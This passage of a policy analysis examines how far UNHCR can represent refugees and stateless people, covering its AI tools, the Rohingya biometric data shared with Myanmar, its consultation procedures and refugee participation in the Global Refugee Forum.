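In a 1998 agreement with Jordan, UNHCR accepted limits on what refugees could say. According to Kagan, the agreement required refugees not to embarrass the government in its foreign relations or by giving interviews to the media. If a recognized refugee broke this rule, UNHCR would try to resettle them in another country. Kagan doubted that UNHCR had the legal authority to make such a bargain. In return, Jordan, which had not joined the Refugee Convention, promised not to send refugees back to danger. UNHCR may well have been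 right that safety mattered more than interviews, but the refugees were not a party to the agreement.

Refugees who disagree with UNHCR have few ways to change its decisions. In 2005 Sudanese refugees demonstrated for months near its offices in Cairo after it suspended individual decisions on most Sudanese cases and cut back resettlement. Egyptian police broke up the protest camp by force, and 27 people died, around half of them children. Refugees can rarely sue UNHCR because UN agencies have immunity in national courts. The host state may be legally responsible if it relies on a wrong decision by UNHCR, though in practice each institution can blame the other. Kagan points out that the state's responsibility helps little where refugees cannot reach an effective court.

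Miller (2018), in *UNHCR as a Surrogate State*, studied Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda and found that UNHCR has less influence on a host government's refugee policy where it acts like a state, doing much of the government's work. If this holds elsewhere, the refugees who depend most on UNHCR live where it has the least influence over the government.

### UNHCR's own AI systems

UNHCR is in an awkward position to represent displaced people on AI because it uses AI on them. UNHCR (2025) set out its plans in a document called the AI Approach, published in August 2025. It covers tools in use alongside others still in development:

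| Use | What it would do | Why displaced people might want a say |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Gateway and Help.AI | Answer questions about services and rights, and help people register or book appointments | A wrong answer could cost someone aid or a deadline |
| Interview transcription | Produce a written record of interviews, including those that decide refugee status | An error could damage a person's credibility |
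| Analysis of delays | Find bottlenecks in UNHCR's refugee status procedures, without deciding cases | It could affect whose cases move faster |
| Anomaly detection | Look for irregularities in registration, aid and resettlement data | It could treat an honest person as a suspect |
| Feedback analysis | Transcribe, translate and summarize what refugees say in interviews and focus groups | It could lose unusual or minority views |
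| Early warning | Forecast the scale, timing and direction of displacement | Governments might use a forecast to close a border |

Some of these tools could do a lot of good. UNHCR conducts about 25,000 refugee status interviews a year, each lasting three hours on average, and estimates that automatic transcription could save up to 25,000 hours of work. A better record would also protect applicants. But UNHCR uses these interviews to decide whether to recognize someone as a refugee, so mistakes in the transcripts matter as much as mistakes in the British asylum summaries.

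Anomaly detection shows the conflict of interest most clearly. UNHCR registers an average of 100,000 refugees a month and wants to catch duplicates and what it calls "beneficiary-driven misrepresentation". It has good reason to, because fraud takes aid from other refugees and alarms donors. But UNHCR also has to decide how many honest people the software may flag for each false claim it finds. The description of the tool gives no error rate and no procedure for a refugee to object. UNHCR would normally take up a refugee's complaint with the authorities, but a complaint about the threshold for flagging people would be about UNHCR's own decision.

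In its AI Approach, UNHCR promises to ensure that displaced and stateless communities are "co-designing AI initiatives" and to involve them in initial design and testing. It also says it will advocate for their participation throughout the life of AI systems and encourage direct contact between them and technology companies. These promises add to its existing duties to consult the people it serves.

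The promises are weaker on who makes the final decision. UNHCR assigns oversight to a governance board, a high-level working group, a forum of senior managers and technical experts, and a board that reviews software. It does not mention displaced or stateless members on any of these bodies. A refugee may therefore help design a chatbot's menus without a say in whether UNHCR builds the chatbot or buys fraud detection first.

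UNHCR also wants help from AI companies. The AI Approach invites technology corporations to contribute money and expertise, and in an explainer of 9 July 2026 UNHCR (2026) included "frontier labs", the companies that build the most advanced models, among the partners it will seek. This is understandable after a year of severe cuts, but UNHCR could be asking a company for engineers while pressing it to change how its model treats stateless people. If UNHCR published both requests, outsiders could judge whether one had softened the other.

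### What UNHCR said in Geneva in July 2026

The AI Approach commits UNHCR to contributing actively to the AI Dialogue. In the week of the Dialogue, UNHCR's main public statements were about the AI for Good summit, which the UN held in Geneva at about the same time. In a press release before the summit, *AI can help protect forcibly displaced* (2026), UNHCR's head of innovation, Hovig Etyemezian, said that decisions affecting people's lives "must remain in human hands". UNHCR also said that it works with refugee-led organizations to design solutions. It listed pilots in Somalia, Ukraine, Tanzania and Burundi, among other places, but did not say which refugees helped design any of them.

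At the summit, UNHCR's adviser on information integrity, Gisella Lomax, warned that AI was worsening the spread of misinformation and hate speech against refugees. Dhaka Tribune (2026) reports that she urged technology companies to "partner, invest and collaborate with humanitarian organizations", and that UNHCR wants content moderation to work in less common languages. Refugees would probably support better moderation in their languages, and a large UN agency has a better chance of getting it than a Rohingya teacher does. But the reported appeal asks companies to work with humanitarian organizations, not with displaced people themselves.

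The explainer described how staff used an internal AI assistant called SHAPE, which searches databases and summarizes reports and field observations, to help draft the 2026–2029 strategy for Bangladesh. UNHCR says that people checked the data and the results. A protection officer who worked on the strategy said, without giving figures, that the time saved let staff sit down with refugees and local people. If so, AI gave refugees more opportunity to comment on a strategy that governs much of their lives, although a model had helped to write that draft from other people's reports about them.

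UNHCR acknowledges in the same explainer that giving AI access to its internal systems could endanger people's lives by leaking information such as their ethnicity or their reasons for seeking asylum. The Rohingya had reason to worry about their data well before UNHCR adopted these tools.

### The Rohingya registration data

In late 2017, after the Myanmar army had driven hundreds of thousands of Rohingya into Bangladesh, the two governments agreed on a process for sending them back. Bangladesh had to supply details of each refugee so that Myanmar could check who was eligible to return. UNHCR signed a data-sharing agreement with Bangladesh in January 2018, and in June they began jointly registering the refugees, taking fingerprints, iris scans, photographs and family details. Refugees received a "Smart Card", which they needed for food, healthcare and other services.

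Between 2018 and 2021, Bangladesh gave Myanmar at least 830,000 names with biometric and other data, and Myanmar cleared about 42,000 people for return. UNHCR says it had no part in drawing up the lists, but it confirmed that the data in those sent from 2019 onwards came from the joint registration. That data was sent in non-digital form, such as images of thumbprints. An independent evaluation that UNHCR published in 2018 noted that Bangladesh's own earlier registration lacked the detail Myanmar would require. UNHCR's involvement in the joint registration therefore seems to have made the lists more useful to Myanmar.

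Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) concluded that UNHCR had broken its own rules. Its researchers interviewed 24 registered refugees and 20 aid workers, journalists and others.

- Of the 24 refugees, 23 said they had thought the exercise was only for the card, services and a head count.
- The other man said a UNHCR officer did ask whether his data could go to Myanmar, but he believed that refusing would cost him the card.
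- One refugee found a box ticked "yes" to sharing on the receipt he took home, though he said nobody had asked him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read.
- Myanmar had cleared 21 of them for return. All 21 went into hiding in other camps because they feared that Bangladesh would force them back.

Twenty-four interviews are too few to show how often this happened among hundreds of thousands of people. The interviewees were also not typical, since 21 of them were on the lists of people cleared for return, and only 12 of those 21 had joined the lists in 2019, when Bangladesh was using the joint data. The written rules are stronger evidence. UNHCR's guidelines say that it should not share information on individual cases with the authorities of the country of origin, and its handbook warns against linking registration to repatriation because refugees may think they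 must agree to return to get aid. UNHCR had done several smaller risk assessments, but it admitted that it had not carried out the "full-fledged" data protection impact assessment its policy required.

UNHCR denied wrongdoing. It said staff had explained all the purposes and asked separately about sharing data with Myanmar, and that people who refused would still have received a card. Most Rohingya had no papers proving they came from Myanmar, so a record of their origin could protect their right to go home. UNHCR also said it had found no harm from sharing the data, though it accepted that a fuller explanation might have helped in some cases. In a public statement reported in Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group*, it said it had clear policies to keep refugees' data safe.

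UNHCR's argument about the right to return is serious. UNHCR had also persuaded Bangladesh to print on the cards that the holder should be protected from forced return, and at the time of the report Bangladesh had not sent anyone back by force. But UNHCR's public messages were confusing at best. In September 2018, a registration officer said on a Rohingya radio show that the card had no connection with repatriation, but also that Bangladesh would share some limited information with Myanmar. That November, refugees protested against the registration, partly because they feared their data would be shared in this way. UNHCR decided that the registration was in the refugees' interest and continued.

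Later events make the original consent look even less adequate. In February 2021 the army that had expelled the Rohingya seized full control of Myanmar's government, which already had the lists. In April 2025 Bangladesh announced that Myanmar had confirmed 180,000 people on the lists as eligible to return, with another 70,000 awaiting final checks of their names and photographs. People confirmed as eligible may not be willing to return. UNHCR adopted a new general policy on data protection in 2022. A better policy can prevent another such transfer, but refugees who have changed their minds about sharing their details cannot get them back from Myanmar.

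An AI system for matching faces or detecting fraud would rely on records like those from the joint registration, though the registration itself was not an AI project. People who had agreed to a ration card would not necessarily have agreed to this use of their records either.

### The four questions for each trustee

| Question | UNHCR | Host state |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the speaker? | The General Assembly elects the High Commissioner, who appoints the staff | Citizens in a democracy, or whoever holds power elsewhere |
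| Who can replace the speaker? | States, which also control the money | Citizens at best, but not refugees or stateless residents |
| What must the decision-maker do with what the speaker says? | UN bodies must let the High Commissioner speak, but need not agree. Companies need not do anything | Other governments have to deal with it as an equal in the 2027 consultations. Companies must obey its laws if they operate there |
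| Who cannot reach the channel? | People in places where UNHCR has no access, and those who fear losing aid if they complain | People whom the state does not recognize or wants to remove |

For internally displaced people, the second column describes their own government, and they count among its citizens.

UNHCR has an advisory board of organizations led by displaced and stateless people, but the board cannot dismiss the High Commissioner or block a data-sharing agreement. Donors and host states have far more effective ways to object. UNHCR may not always side with them, and many of its staff plainly do not want to, but when refugees and a government want different things, only the government can penalize UNHCR for decisions it dislikes.

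UNHCR is probably still the Rohingya teacher's best chance of being heard by governments in the 2027 consultations. It works in her camp and could pass on her views about chatbots without requiring her to have a passport. Bangladesh could speak with more authority, but it would be reluctant to say anything that suggested she was staying in the country. UNHCR could also leave out her views if it thought them unwise or too political, and she might never find out.

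## Consultation under UNHCR's policies on diversity and accountability

UNHCR's rules require it to ask displaced and stateless people what they think of its work, and in 2024 it consulted more than a quarter of a million people. If the Rohingya teacher in Cox's Bazar ever gives an institution her opinion, it will probably be in one of these consultations. They can change a shelter design or a row of latrines, but they have much less effect on decisions that UNHCR has already made or that others make, such as how an AI company words the rules for its models.

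### The 2018 policy and its ten core actions

UNHCR adopted its Policy on Age, Gender and Diversity in March 2018. Its reasoning is that displacement affects people differently, so a camp committee of older men may not know why girls have stopped going to school. All UNHCR offices must follow the policy, which sets ten obligatory core actions. One is to break down data by age and sex, and by other characteristics where possible. Five concern gender equality, such as giving women half the places in leadership structures under UNHCR's authority. Nine of the ten set a minimum. The exception is a duty to make more women the main recipients of their household's aid, which offices carry out "depending on the context".

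The other four actions make up what aid agencies call accountability to affected people, which means using their power responsibly by listening to the people they help, explaining themselves and letting those people hold them to account. The figures in the table come from UNHCR's *Age, Gender and Diversity Accountability Report 2024* (2025).

| Part | What offices must do | What UNHCR reported for 2024 |
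|---|---|---|
| Participation | Use participatory methods at every stage of a programme | 122 country operations consulted 263,318 people |
| Communication | Plan how to inform people in forms they can use | 13.6 million people visited its help websites |
| Feedback | Run a system for comments and complaints, including confidential ones | 4.3 million people used one, up from 2.5 million in 2023 |
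| Organizational learning | Adapt programmes in response to what people say, and document the changes | Examples of programmes that changed |

The last row matters most to anyone who wants influence, and it is the only row without a number. UNHCR acknowledges that it still has work to do to make the best use of feedback.

The 2018 policy still applies, though UNHCR has since added disability to the minimum breakdown of data in its emergency handbook. It made a bigger change to its method of consultation, issuing a new guide in August 2024.

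### Two wider sets of commitments

UNHCR's policy draws on commitments by the Inter-Agency Standing Committee, which brings together the heads of UN aid agencies and the main networks of other aid organizations. The High Commissioner endorsed the first version of the commitments in 2011, and the Committee revised them in 2017 under four headings: leadership, participation and partnership, information and feedback, and results. The commitments apply to agencies collectively, and UNHCR's policy turns them into instructions for its own offices.

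The collective approach helps refugees, who may not know which agency is responsible for a broken tap. In Niger, UNHCR opened its hotline to the whole aid system, so people could call one number to complain about any agency.

The Core Humanitarian Standard, which aid organizations published in 2014 and revised in 2024, has nine commitments. The first is that people in crisis can exercise their rights and take part in actions and decisions that affect them. The standard is voluntary, but an organization can ask an outside auditor to check whether it complies. Under the 2018 policy, UNHCR's own regional directors monitor compliance, and its headquarters reports on progress. Refugees cannot overturn a decision under any of the three texts.

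### One consultation, step by step

The main method of consultation is the participatory assessment, a set of structured discussions with different groups. UNHCR (2024) explains how to run one in a provisional guide that replaces a 2006 tool.

Suppose UNHCR holds an assessment in the Rohingya teacher's camp, and she wants to report that women feel unsafe using the shared latrines and that a chatbot on her pupils' phones describes the Rohingya as foreigners in Myanmar.

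1. **Choosing the subject.** A team of UNHCR staff, usually with partner organizations, agrees on what it needs to find out. It reviews existing reports and picks a few themes that match UNHCR's areas of work. Latrines fit these areas easily, but a chatbot's account of Rohingya history does not.
2. **Choosing the people.** The team draws up a grid of places and groups, such as women aged 25 to 59, boys aged 10 to 14, and people with disabilities. At a minimum, women and men meet separately, and so do refugees, internally displaced people and stateless people. Staff should not rely on community leaders alone to pick participants. Even so, most people never get an invitation. The 1,764 refugees consulted in Bangladesh in 2024 were fewer than one in 500 of the Rohingya there.
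3. **Holding the discussion.** Up to ten people talk for 60 to 90 minutes with a facilitator, a note-taker and, if necessary, an interpreter. If everyone speaks equally, the teacher has nine minutes at most, including the interpreter's time. The note-taker should write down her point about the chatbot even though it is off the subject.
4. **Sorting the answers.** Staff enter the notes into a digital form with standard categories, which makes it quicker to compare groups and places. The form could also reduce the teacher's objection to a general problem with access to information, and nobody looking at the resulting chart would know what she had objected to.
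5. **Choosing a programme.** UNHCR uses the findings in its planning, alongside other evidence. The guide calls for displaced and stateless communities to be part of strategic planning, but the purpose of the assessment is to inform UNHCR's decision. Safer latrines still have to compete with everything else in the budget.
6. **Receiving complaints.** At any time, the teacher can go to a help desk or a community meeting, or contact UNHCR by phone or message. She chooses the subject herself this time, but the person who answers has to know where to send a complaint about a chatbot.
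7. **Reporting back.** Staff should tell the community what they found and what UNHCR will do about it. If they don't, the teacher cannot tell whether UNHCR rejected her idea or never recorded it.

In Romania, UNHCR consulted 584 displaced people in 15 places and surveyed another 1,073 Ukrainian refugees through the messaging app Telegram. It then completed the last step by using Telegram and its help website to tell people how it had changed its programmes.

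The third step is also odd because facilitators remind participants that they speak for their group and not as individuals. The women of the camp did not choose the teacher to speak for them, and they may not know that she is doing it. By Pitkin's standard she is not their representative, though she may be a very good source of information about their lives.

### What the evidence shows

UNHCR asks its country offices to grade how far they support participation. In 2024, 36 of the 66 offices that reported on refugees and asylum-seekers chose the top grade, "extensive", compared with 25 of 40 the year before. The share fell from 63 to 55 per cent, probably because more offices reported rather than because practice got worse. For internally displaced people, only 7 of 17 offices chose the top grade. The offices grade their own support, and the grades do not measure whether anyone's opinion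 made a difference.

Internally displaced people also have less access to complaint channels. At least three-quarters of refugees and asylum-seekers had access to a safe way of giving feedback in 59 of the 78 operations that reported. The same was true for internally displaced people in only 10 of 22 operations.

The most favourable figure is the 98 per cent satisfaction rate among about 38,700 households interviewed in 74 countries after receiving cash from UNHCR. Only 5 per cent would have preferred goods, which supports giving people money. But families who hope for another payment have a reason to say they are satisfied, and people can be happy with aid they had no part in designing.

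An evaluation published in December 2023 is more critical (UNHCR, 2023). According to the summary (UNHCR, 2024), staff knew the general approach well but had limited knowledge of what the current policy required, especially if they were new. They tended to see the policy as the responsibility of protection officers and to reduce it to participatory assessments or work on gender-based violence. Staff who see it this way could hold focus groups each year and believe they had met their obligations.

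UNHCR (2024) called the evaluation helpful in its formal response. In a follow-up a year after the evaluation came out, UNHCR (2025) recorded that it had completed an information session for all staff. The session may well have taught people about the policy, but it is weak evidence that offices now work differently.

Ground Truth Solutions, a non-profit organization that surveys people affected by crises, asks them whether they can influence the aid they receive. Their answers are closer to a measure of what accountability is supposed to achieve than a count of people consulted. Ground Truth Solutions called its 2022 global report *Listening Is Not Enough* because many more people wanted a say than felt they had one. Its surveys usually cover all the agencies working in a country, so they do not assess UNHCR separately.

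### The funding cuts of 2025

After losing about a quarter of its funding, UNHCR helped 30.7 million people in 2025, 16 per cent fewer than the year before. The consultation figures above predate these cuts, so it is unclear how much consultation has fallen, if at all. UNHCR had already warned in its report for 2024 that cuts, particularly in field offices, could make it harder to keep its commitments on diversity and accountability. UNHCR's *Global Report 2025* (2026) still lists accountability to affected people as an area of strategic focus.

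In Tunisia, partner organizations stopped some of their work in 2024, which left UNHCR less able to meet communities in person. UNHCR set up a contact centre that people could reach by phone, WhatsApp or email. In Ethiopia and Rwanda, a lack of money ended partnerships on including people with disabilities.

More offices will probably replace participatory assessments with a contact centre, as Tunisia did, because an assessment takes two to three weeks and each discussion needs at least two trained people. A contact centre can reach refugees in remote places and lets them raise whatever they like, but only people who have a phone and already know they want to complain will call. In a focus group, staff can also learn what quieter people think, and participants can hear one another's reasons.

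### Asking about aid already decided

Critics of humanitarian consultation say that agencies ask people about aid the agencies have already decided to provide. UNHCR's method could face the same criticism because staff set the objectives and themes before they invite anyone.

A consultation in Kenya illustrates the critics' point. In September 2024, UNHCR and the World Food Programme held more than 300 focus groups and nearly 40 interviews to hear what refugees thought of "the proposed approach" to deciding who should receive aid in the Dadaab, Kakuma and Kalobeyei refugee sites. UNHCR says the answers helped to settle the criteria and to set up a way for households to appeal. But the agencies already had a proposal by then, and refugees were commenting on how to divide an amount of aid that they did not control.

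UNHCR can reply that its policy requires participation at every stage, and that people's answers do change programmes:

- In north-west Syria, people's comments led UNHCR to replace the panel walls of its shelters with concrete blocks and to change the layout to three rooms.
- In Bangladesh, refugee women said that they felt unsafe in shared washing and toilet facilities. UNHCR built ten hygiene centres for women, which served 325 of them.
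- In Mozambique, feedback led to a rehabilitation centre in the Maratane settlement, so that people with disabilities made fewer long and costly trips to the provincial capital. It served 117 people.

The Mozambican case is the best answer to the critics, because people got a service that had not existed there before. The Bangladeshi case suggests that the teacher's complaint about latrines would have a fair chance of being acted on. These examples show that feedback can work, but not how often it does, because UNHCR picked them itself and does not say how many requests it turned down.

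On this evidence, the critics are mostly right about budgets and about who gets aid, but too pessimistic about design. Refugees still have some influence. For example, a right of appeal can determine whether a Kenyan household gets assistance, even if nobody asked the household about the size of the budget.

UNHCR may also agree with refugees but lack the power to make the change they want. Refugees in Indonesia repeatedly complained that the national health insurance scheme excluded them. UNHCR commissioned a study and used it to press for them to be included, but the government decides who can join.

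### Asking how an AI model should behave

The teacher's complaint about the chatbot is like the Indonesian one because someone outside UNHCR makes the decision. The policy obliges UNHCR to adapt its own programmes in response to what she says, but does not oblige OpenAI to read the notes.

UNHCR has consulted refugees about AI on a small scale. In Hungary, it asked 104 Ukrainian refugees about their needs and the risks they saw online, to inform an AI tool that recommends responses to protection risks. Asking what any model should value is harder than asking about one product, because the assessment method is designed to identify risks, causes and solutions. The teacher could easily name the risk in a chatbot that misdescribes her people, but she might need more than her nine minutes to decide whether a model should state her account as fact, present it alongside the Myanmar government's,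 or refuse to take sides.

Focus groups would be better than a survey at finding questions that nobody at a company had thought of, and at showing where women and men in the same camp disagree. The company would need a survey to measure how many refugees hold each view, because focus groups, as UNHCR tells its staff, are not meant to be statistically representative.

UNHCR's consultation procedure has advantages over the AI companies' own exercises for asking refugees and stateless people what AI should value. Where stateless people are present, it includes them as a separate group. Participants can speak in their own language and don't need a passport or an internet connection. UNHCR's staff also know how to discuss a dangerous subject safely. They must tell participants that their answers will not affect their aid, though people who remember what happened to the Rohingya registration data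 may not believe it.

An AI company could use UNHCR's consultation method if it took over the steps that UNHCR cannot perform. It would have to consult people in the camps before settling the rule in question, pay for the discussions, and read the full notes as well as the coded summary. It would then have to tell participants what it had changed and why. UNHCR could add AI to its discussion themes, but unless a company committed to these steps, the agency could only pass on what participants said.

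## Refugee participation under the Global Compact on Refugees

In UNHCR consultations, staff collect answers from refugees near where they live. The Global Compact on Refugees gives a few hundred people more direct access by letting them attend the Geneva meetings where governments, companies and aid agencies promise to help refugees and later report on what they did. In 2019, fewer than 3 per cent of attendees had been displaced or stateless. By December 2025, the share was more than one in six. Examples of decisions that changed because they attended are much harder to find.

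### What the Compact says

The United Nations' *Global Compact on Refugees*, which the General Assembly affirmed in December 2018, is mainly about sharing the cost and work of hosting refugees more fairly between states. Its four objectives, which do not include giving refugees a say, are to ease pressure on host countries, make refugees more self-reliant, open more routes to third countries and improve conditions for return.

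The Global Compact on Refugees treats refugee participation as a way of reaching its objectives, not as one of them. Paragraph 34, which UNHCR's *Meaningful Refugee Participation in Practice* quotes, states that responses are "most effective when they actively and meaningfully engage" the people they are meant to help. It also commits states and others to explore how best to include refugees in key forums, and paragraph 106 commits them to facilitate refugees' participation in the Global Refugee Forum. Paragraph 3 lists refugees last, after the media, among those who might contribute alongside states.

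Paragraph 34 gives a practical reason for refugee participation, so an official who believes she can get equally good results without refugees could accept the whole paragraph and still not invite any. The Independent Declaration avoids this problem by treating participation as a right, but it has no more legal force than the Compact, which describes itself as "not legally binding" and lets each state decide what to contribute. A government can therefore come to Geneva without any refugees and break no rule.

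The Compact also covers refugees more fully than stateless or internally displaced people. It has one paragraph on statelessness, and it mentions internally displaced people mainly in connection with crises that also produced refugees. In practice, all three groups can attend its meetings.

### From a pledge to its review

A pledge is a voluntary promise, for example of money, resettlement places or a change in the law. Governments make pledges, and so do companies, charities and refugee-led organizations. The cycle lasts four years:

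1. **Drafting.** A government or organization works out what it will promise. It can join a multi-stakeholder pledge, which gathers many promises on one theme, such as higher education, under common goals.
2. **Announcement.** Ministers and others present their pledges at the Global Refugee Forum. The next one is in 2027.
3. **Implementation.** Those who pledged carry out their promises and send UNHCR regular updates.
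4. **Stocktaking.** Participants in each country, region and multi-stakeholder pledge assess how far they have got.
5. **Review.** Everyone meets at the Progress Review, halfway between forums, and should then adjust what is not working.

UNHCR's *Outcomes of the Global Refugee Forum Progress Review 2025* counts 3,440 pledges, of which 20 per cent were fulfilled and 45 per cent were in progress. About a third were neither.

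*Towards Influence*, UNHCR's report on how displaced and stateless people took part in the Progress Review, finds that they or their organizations have some role in 27 of the 47 multi-stakeholder pledges. Nine pledges have a refugee-led organization as an official co-lead. For example, the Bondeko Refugee Livelihoods Centre in Uganda co-leads the pledge on localization, which aims to move money and decisions towards local organizations. A co-lead can influence a pledge while it is being written, whereas an adviser in a less formal reference group may only get to comment.

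UNHCR has also added a question on participation to its update form. By March 2026, organizations had reported in 940 updates that displaced or stateless people had taken part meaningfully in carrying out a pledge. These organizations are judging their own pledges, and UNHCR acknowledges that the quality of their answers varies and that refugees are more involved in developing pledges than in what happens afterwards.

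### Attendance from 2019 to 2025

UNHCR counts participants with "lived experience", meaning people who are or once were displaced or stateless.

| Meeting | With lived experience | All participants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum, 2019 | About 70 | 3,000 | Under 3 per cent |
| Progress Review, 2021 (partly online) | 77 | 1,800 | 4.3 per cent |
| Forum, 2023 | 328 registered | 4,200 registered | 8 per cent |
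| Progress Review, 2025 | 260 present | 1,486 present | 17.5 per cent |

Refugees' share of participants more than doubled between 2023 and 2025 because far fewer other people attended. The 2023 figure counts everyone who registered, while the 2025 figure counts people whose badges staff scanned at the entrance. If we count registrations for both years, the number of refugees barely changed, from 328 to 330. The 2021 Progress Review is a better comparison, and the increase since then is large, although that meeting took place during the pandemic.

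Even so, keeping the number steady through a year of severe cuts was an achievement. Switzerland and the United Kingdom paid for UNHCR to sponsor 127 people. That figure includes some other local actors, but presumably most of the 127 had lived experience.

The category of lived experience also includes people who are no longer refugees or stateless. Zakia Khudadadi, the Paralympic medallist who spoke at the opening, fled Afghanistan and is now a French citizen. Of the 260, 23 came in government delegations, but only seven of those were refugee advisers, and the other 16 were presumably delegates who had once been displaced themselves. Former refugees may understand displacement better than anyone else present, but many of them can now vote their government out of office.

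Only 12 participants were aged 18 to 25. UNHCR notes that too few participants lived in the Middle East and North Africa or in West and Central Africa, although both regions contain major host countries.

### How many of the 260 were stateless

There is no reliable count of how many of the 260 people were stateless. Only 218 told UNHCR what kind of experience they had, and each chose the category they identified with most. Nearly half chose "refugee". UNHCR describes statelessness as present but "comparatively smaller". A stateless Rohingya refugee might well have picked "refugee", so even an exact count of those who chose statelessness would probably be too low.

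The most reliable figure on stateless participation is the nine representatives of six organizations led by stateless people, who made up 3.5 per cent of the participants with lived experience. Some of the nine may not be stateless themselves, and other stateless people may have come as individuals or with other organizations. UNHCR also counts 153 representatives of organizations led by displaced and stateless people, but its figures for refugee-led, stateless-led and internally displaced-led organizations add up to only 126.

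Eight people represented organizations led by internally displaced people, who make up most of the world's displaced population. One workshop at the Review recommended bringing an existing advisory group of internally displaced people into the Forum process, which suggests organizers had noticed this underrepresentation.

### Advisers, boards and a joint statement

Refugee advisers join governments' official delegations. According to UNHCR's *Meaningful participation of refugees and stateless people in the Global Refugee Forum* (2023), only one state included a refugee adviser in 2019. In 2025, seven did: Australia, Canada, Germany, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The Australian, British and Canadian advisers each delivered part of their government's statement in the plenary.

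A refugee who advises a government delegation can talk to ministers and attend bilateral meetings, which refugees in other roles struggle to arrange. But the government chooses its adviser and approves what the delegation says. An adviser who disagrees with the government's border policy can say so in private but is unlikely to raise her objection in the national statement.

Advisers are more likely to have a lasting role in countries with a standing advisory body. Australia, Canada, Germany and New Zealand chose their advisers through such bodies. Germany set up its Refugee Advisory Board after making a pledge at the 2023 Forum, and New Zealand's panel helped check progress on seven of its government's pledges. Ministers may ignore a standing panel's advice, but the panel can raise the matter again the following year.

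UNHCR's own Advisory Board now consists of 17 organizations led by displaced and stateless people. Members spoke at all four preparatory meetings for the Progress Review, helped design an orientation day for about 160 participants, and planned a closing discussion with the High Commissioner. The Board also led the drafting of a joint statement for the opening session, based on a survey and two online discussions that involved 96 organizations led by displaced and stateless people.

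In the resulting *Global Refugee Statement* (2025), published by UNHCR, the Board told governments that "consultation without decision-making power is not meaningful participation". It called for a firm defence of the Refugee Convention, refugee participation at all levels of UNHCR's governance, and better funding for organizations led by displaced and stateless people. Fifty-nine such organizations endorsed the statement, and another 49 civil society groups supported it. Nour Jarrouj, a Syrian refugee and Board member, read it to the plenary, but governments were not required to respond.

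### Regional bodies and a Ugandan town

Participation in Geneva would matter less if refugees had a say in the places where officials decide about permits, schools and land. Some regional and local bodies now give them a say.

In November 2024 the Intergovernmental Authority on Development (IGAD), a bloc of East African states, launched a Refugee Engagement Forum to bring refugees into its policymaking. A year later the forum contributed to a meeting in Djibouti that reviewed the region's pledges. Governments in Latin America and the Caribbean adopted the 2024 Chile Declaration, which calls the participation of refugees and displaced and stateless people in policies about them "an indispensable condition" for those policies to work. The declaration's action plan called for a refugee-led network to follow up on it, and refugees have since created one.

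In Koboko, a town in north-western Uganda, refugees are formally represented in municipal government, according to the organizers of a side event at which the mayor spoke. UNHCR presents the town as a model but does not say how many representatives there are, who chooses them or whether they can vote. Without these details, it is unclear whether the representatives share in decisions or only attend meetings.

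Koboko's council is probably the furthest from AI policy of all the bodies described here, but it is also the one whose decision-makers a refugee is most likely to meet in the street.

### Decisions that refugees changed

The clearest outcome of the Progress Review for a group of refugees also concerns Koboko. During the event, the non-profit Independent Diplomat brought the town's mayor together with three Ugandan refugee-led organizations. They later signed an agreement that lets the organizations operate in the town's urban areas and take part in planning policy for urban refugees. All the signatories were based in Uganda, so the agreement may be better evidence of how hard it is for refugees to meet officials where they live than of the power of a global forum.

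There are three other candidates:

- **The programme.** In July 2025 UNHCR asked organizations led by displaced and stateless people what the Review should discuss, and their top five themes all appeared in the final programme. But R-SEAT's *Participation for Purpose*, published in August 2026, adds that participants chose from a preliminary list that UNHCR had supplied. They may have changed the order of priorities more than the choice.
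- **UNHCR's support for participants.** After the 2023 Forum, refugees asked for participation that continued between events and for equal treatment of individuals and organizations. UNHCR then gave priority to people already involved, and participants said that organizations got more support in 2025.
- **Funding in Malawi.** Cecile Losamandjo Pango, a refugee leader there, told the closing session that attending in 2023 had led her and other women to train in negotiation. They went on to obtain money for 25 women-led organizations.

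These gains are mostly in access and money. Neither UNHCR's account of participation nor R-SEAT's assessment identifies a national law, budget or asylum rule that a government changed because refugees at the Review asked it to. One panellist said that refugees on decision-making committees in Mexico had helped bring about structural solutions instead of case-by-case responses, but the published summary does not identify any of those solutions.

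Refugees may still have influenced policy. Laws take years and have many authors, and ministers seldom say publicly that an informal conversation changed their minds. But both organizations want to show that participation works, and one good example would have supported that claim better than attendance figures.

### What UNHCR and R-SEAT found

Neither organization is a neutral judge. UNHCR co-hosted the event, funded many participants and relied mainly on self-reported information. R-SEAT campaigns for refugee participation, sits on UNHCR's Advisory Board and helped to run the official training. Its findings, which it calls indicative, draw on 18 interviews, mostly with people based in East Africa and Latin America, and on feedback from five people whose attendance it supported.

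Of the participants who answered UNHCR's survey, 64 per cent said the event had directly advanced or fulfilled their goals, and the rest said it had done so somewhat. These answers are probably sincere, since many people had come to find partners and donors. But 99 per cent also wanted an invitation to the 2027 Forum, and UNHCR helps to decide who gets one, so they may have had a reason to answer favourably.

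R-SEAT found that refugees mostly filled roles that others had designed. Every one of the 27 side events had at least one speaker with lived experience, a first for these meetings. But panels usually consisted of short prepared statements with few or no audience questions, so a refugee could describe a problem without being able to challenge an official's reply. One member of an advisory body asked UNHCR staff for introductions to government representatives and never got them.

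UNHCR and R-SEAT give different accounts of LGBTIQ+ refugees, but both can be right because they measure different things. UNHCR counts at least 13 participants from organizations led by LGBTIQ+ displaced people and summarizes the plenary statement that one of them gave. R-SEAT mentions the same statement but found the subject largely absent from side events and policy discussions.

UNHCR and R-SEAT both report a persistent gap between taking part and having influence. Participants described this gap in UNHCR's own debriefing, which involved 166 people. UNHCR published and accepted the criticism despite having reasons to play it down, which makes it more convincing than the same finding from R-SEAT's small sample. The size of the gap is unknown because nobody has tracked what happened to refugees' proposals. R-SEAT wants UNHCR to define indicators for this before 2027.

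### Is participation becoming a norm?

R-SEAT describes refugee participation as an emerging norm, a claim that James Milner, Mustafa Alio and Rez Gardi developed in their 2022 article. Alio is one of R-SEAT's directors and Gardi also speaks for it, so two of the three have been working to bring about the change the article describes. Their involvement is a reason to test the claim, though not to reject it.

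In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink argued that a norm first emerges through the efforts of committed advocates, then spreads quickly once enough states have adopted it, and finally becomes so ordinary that nobody argues about it. The tipping point seldom comes before about a third of states have adopted the norm, though some states matter more than others.

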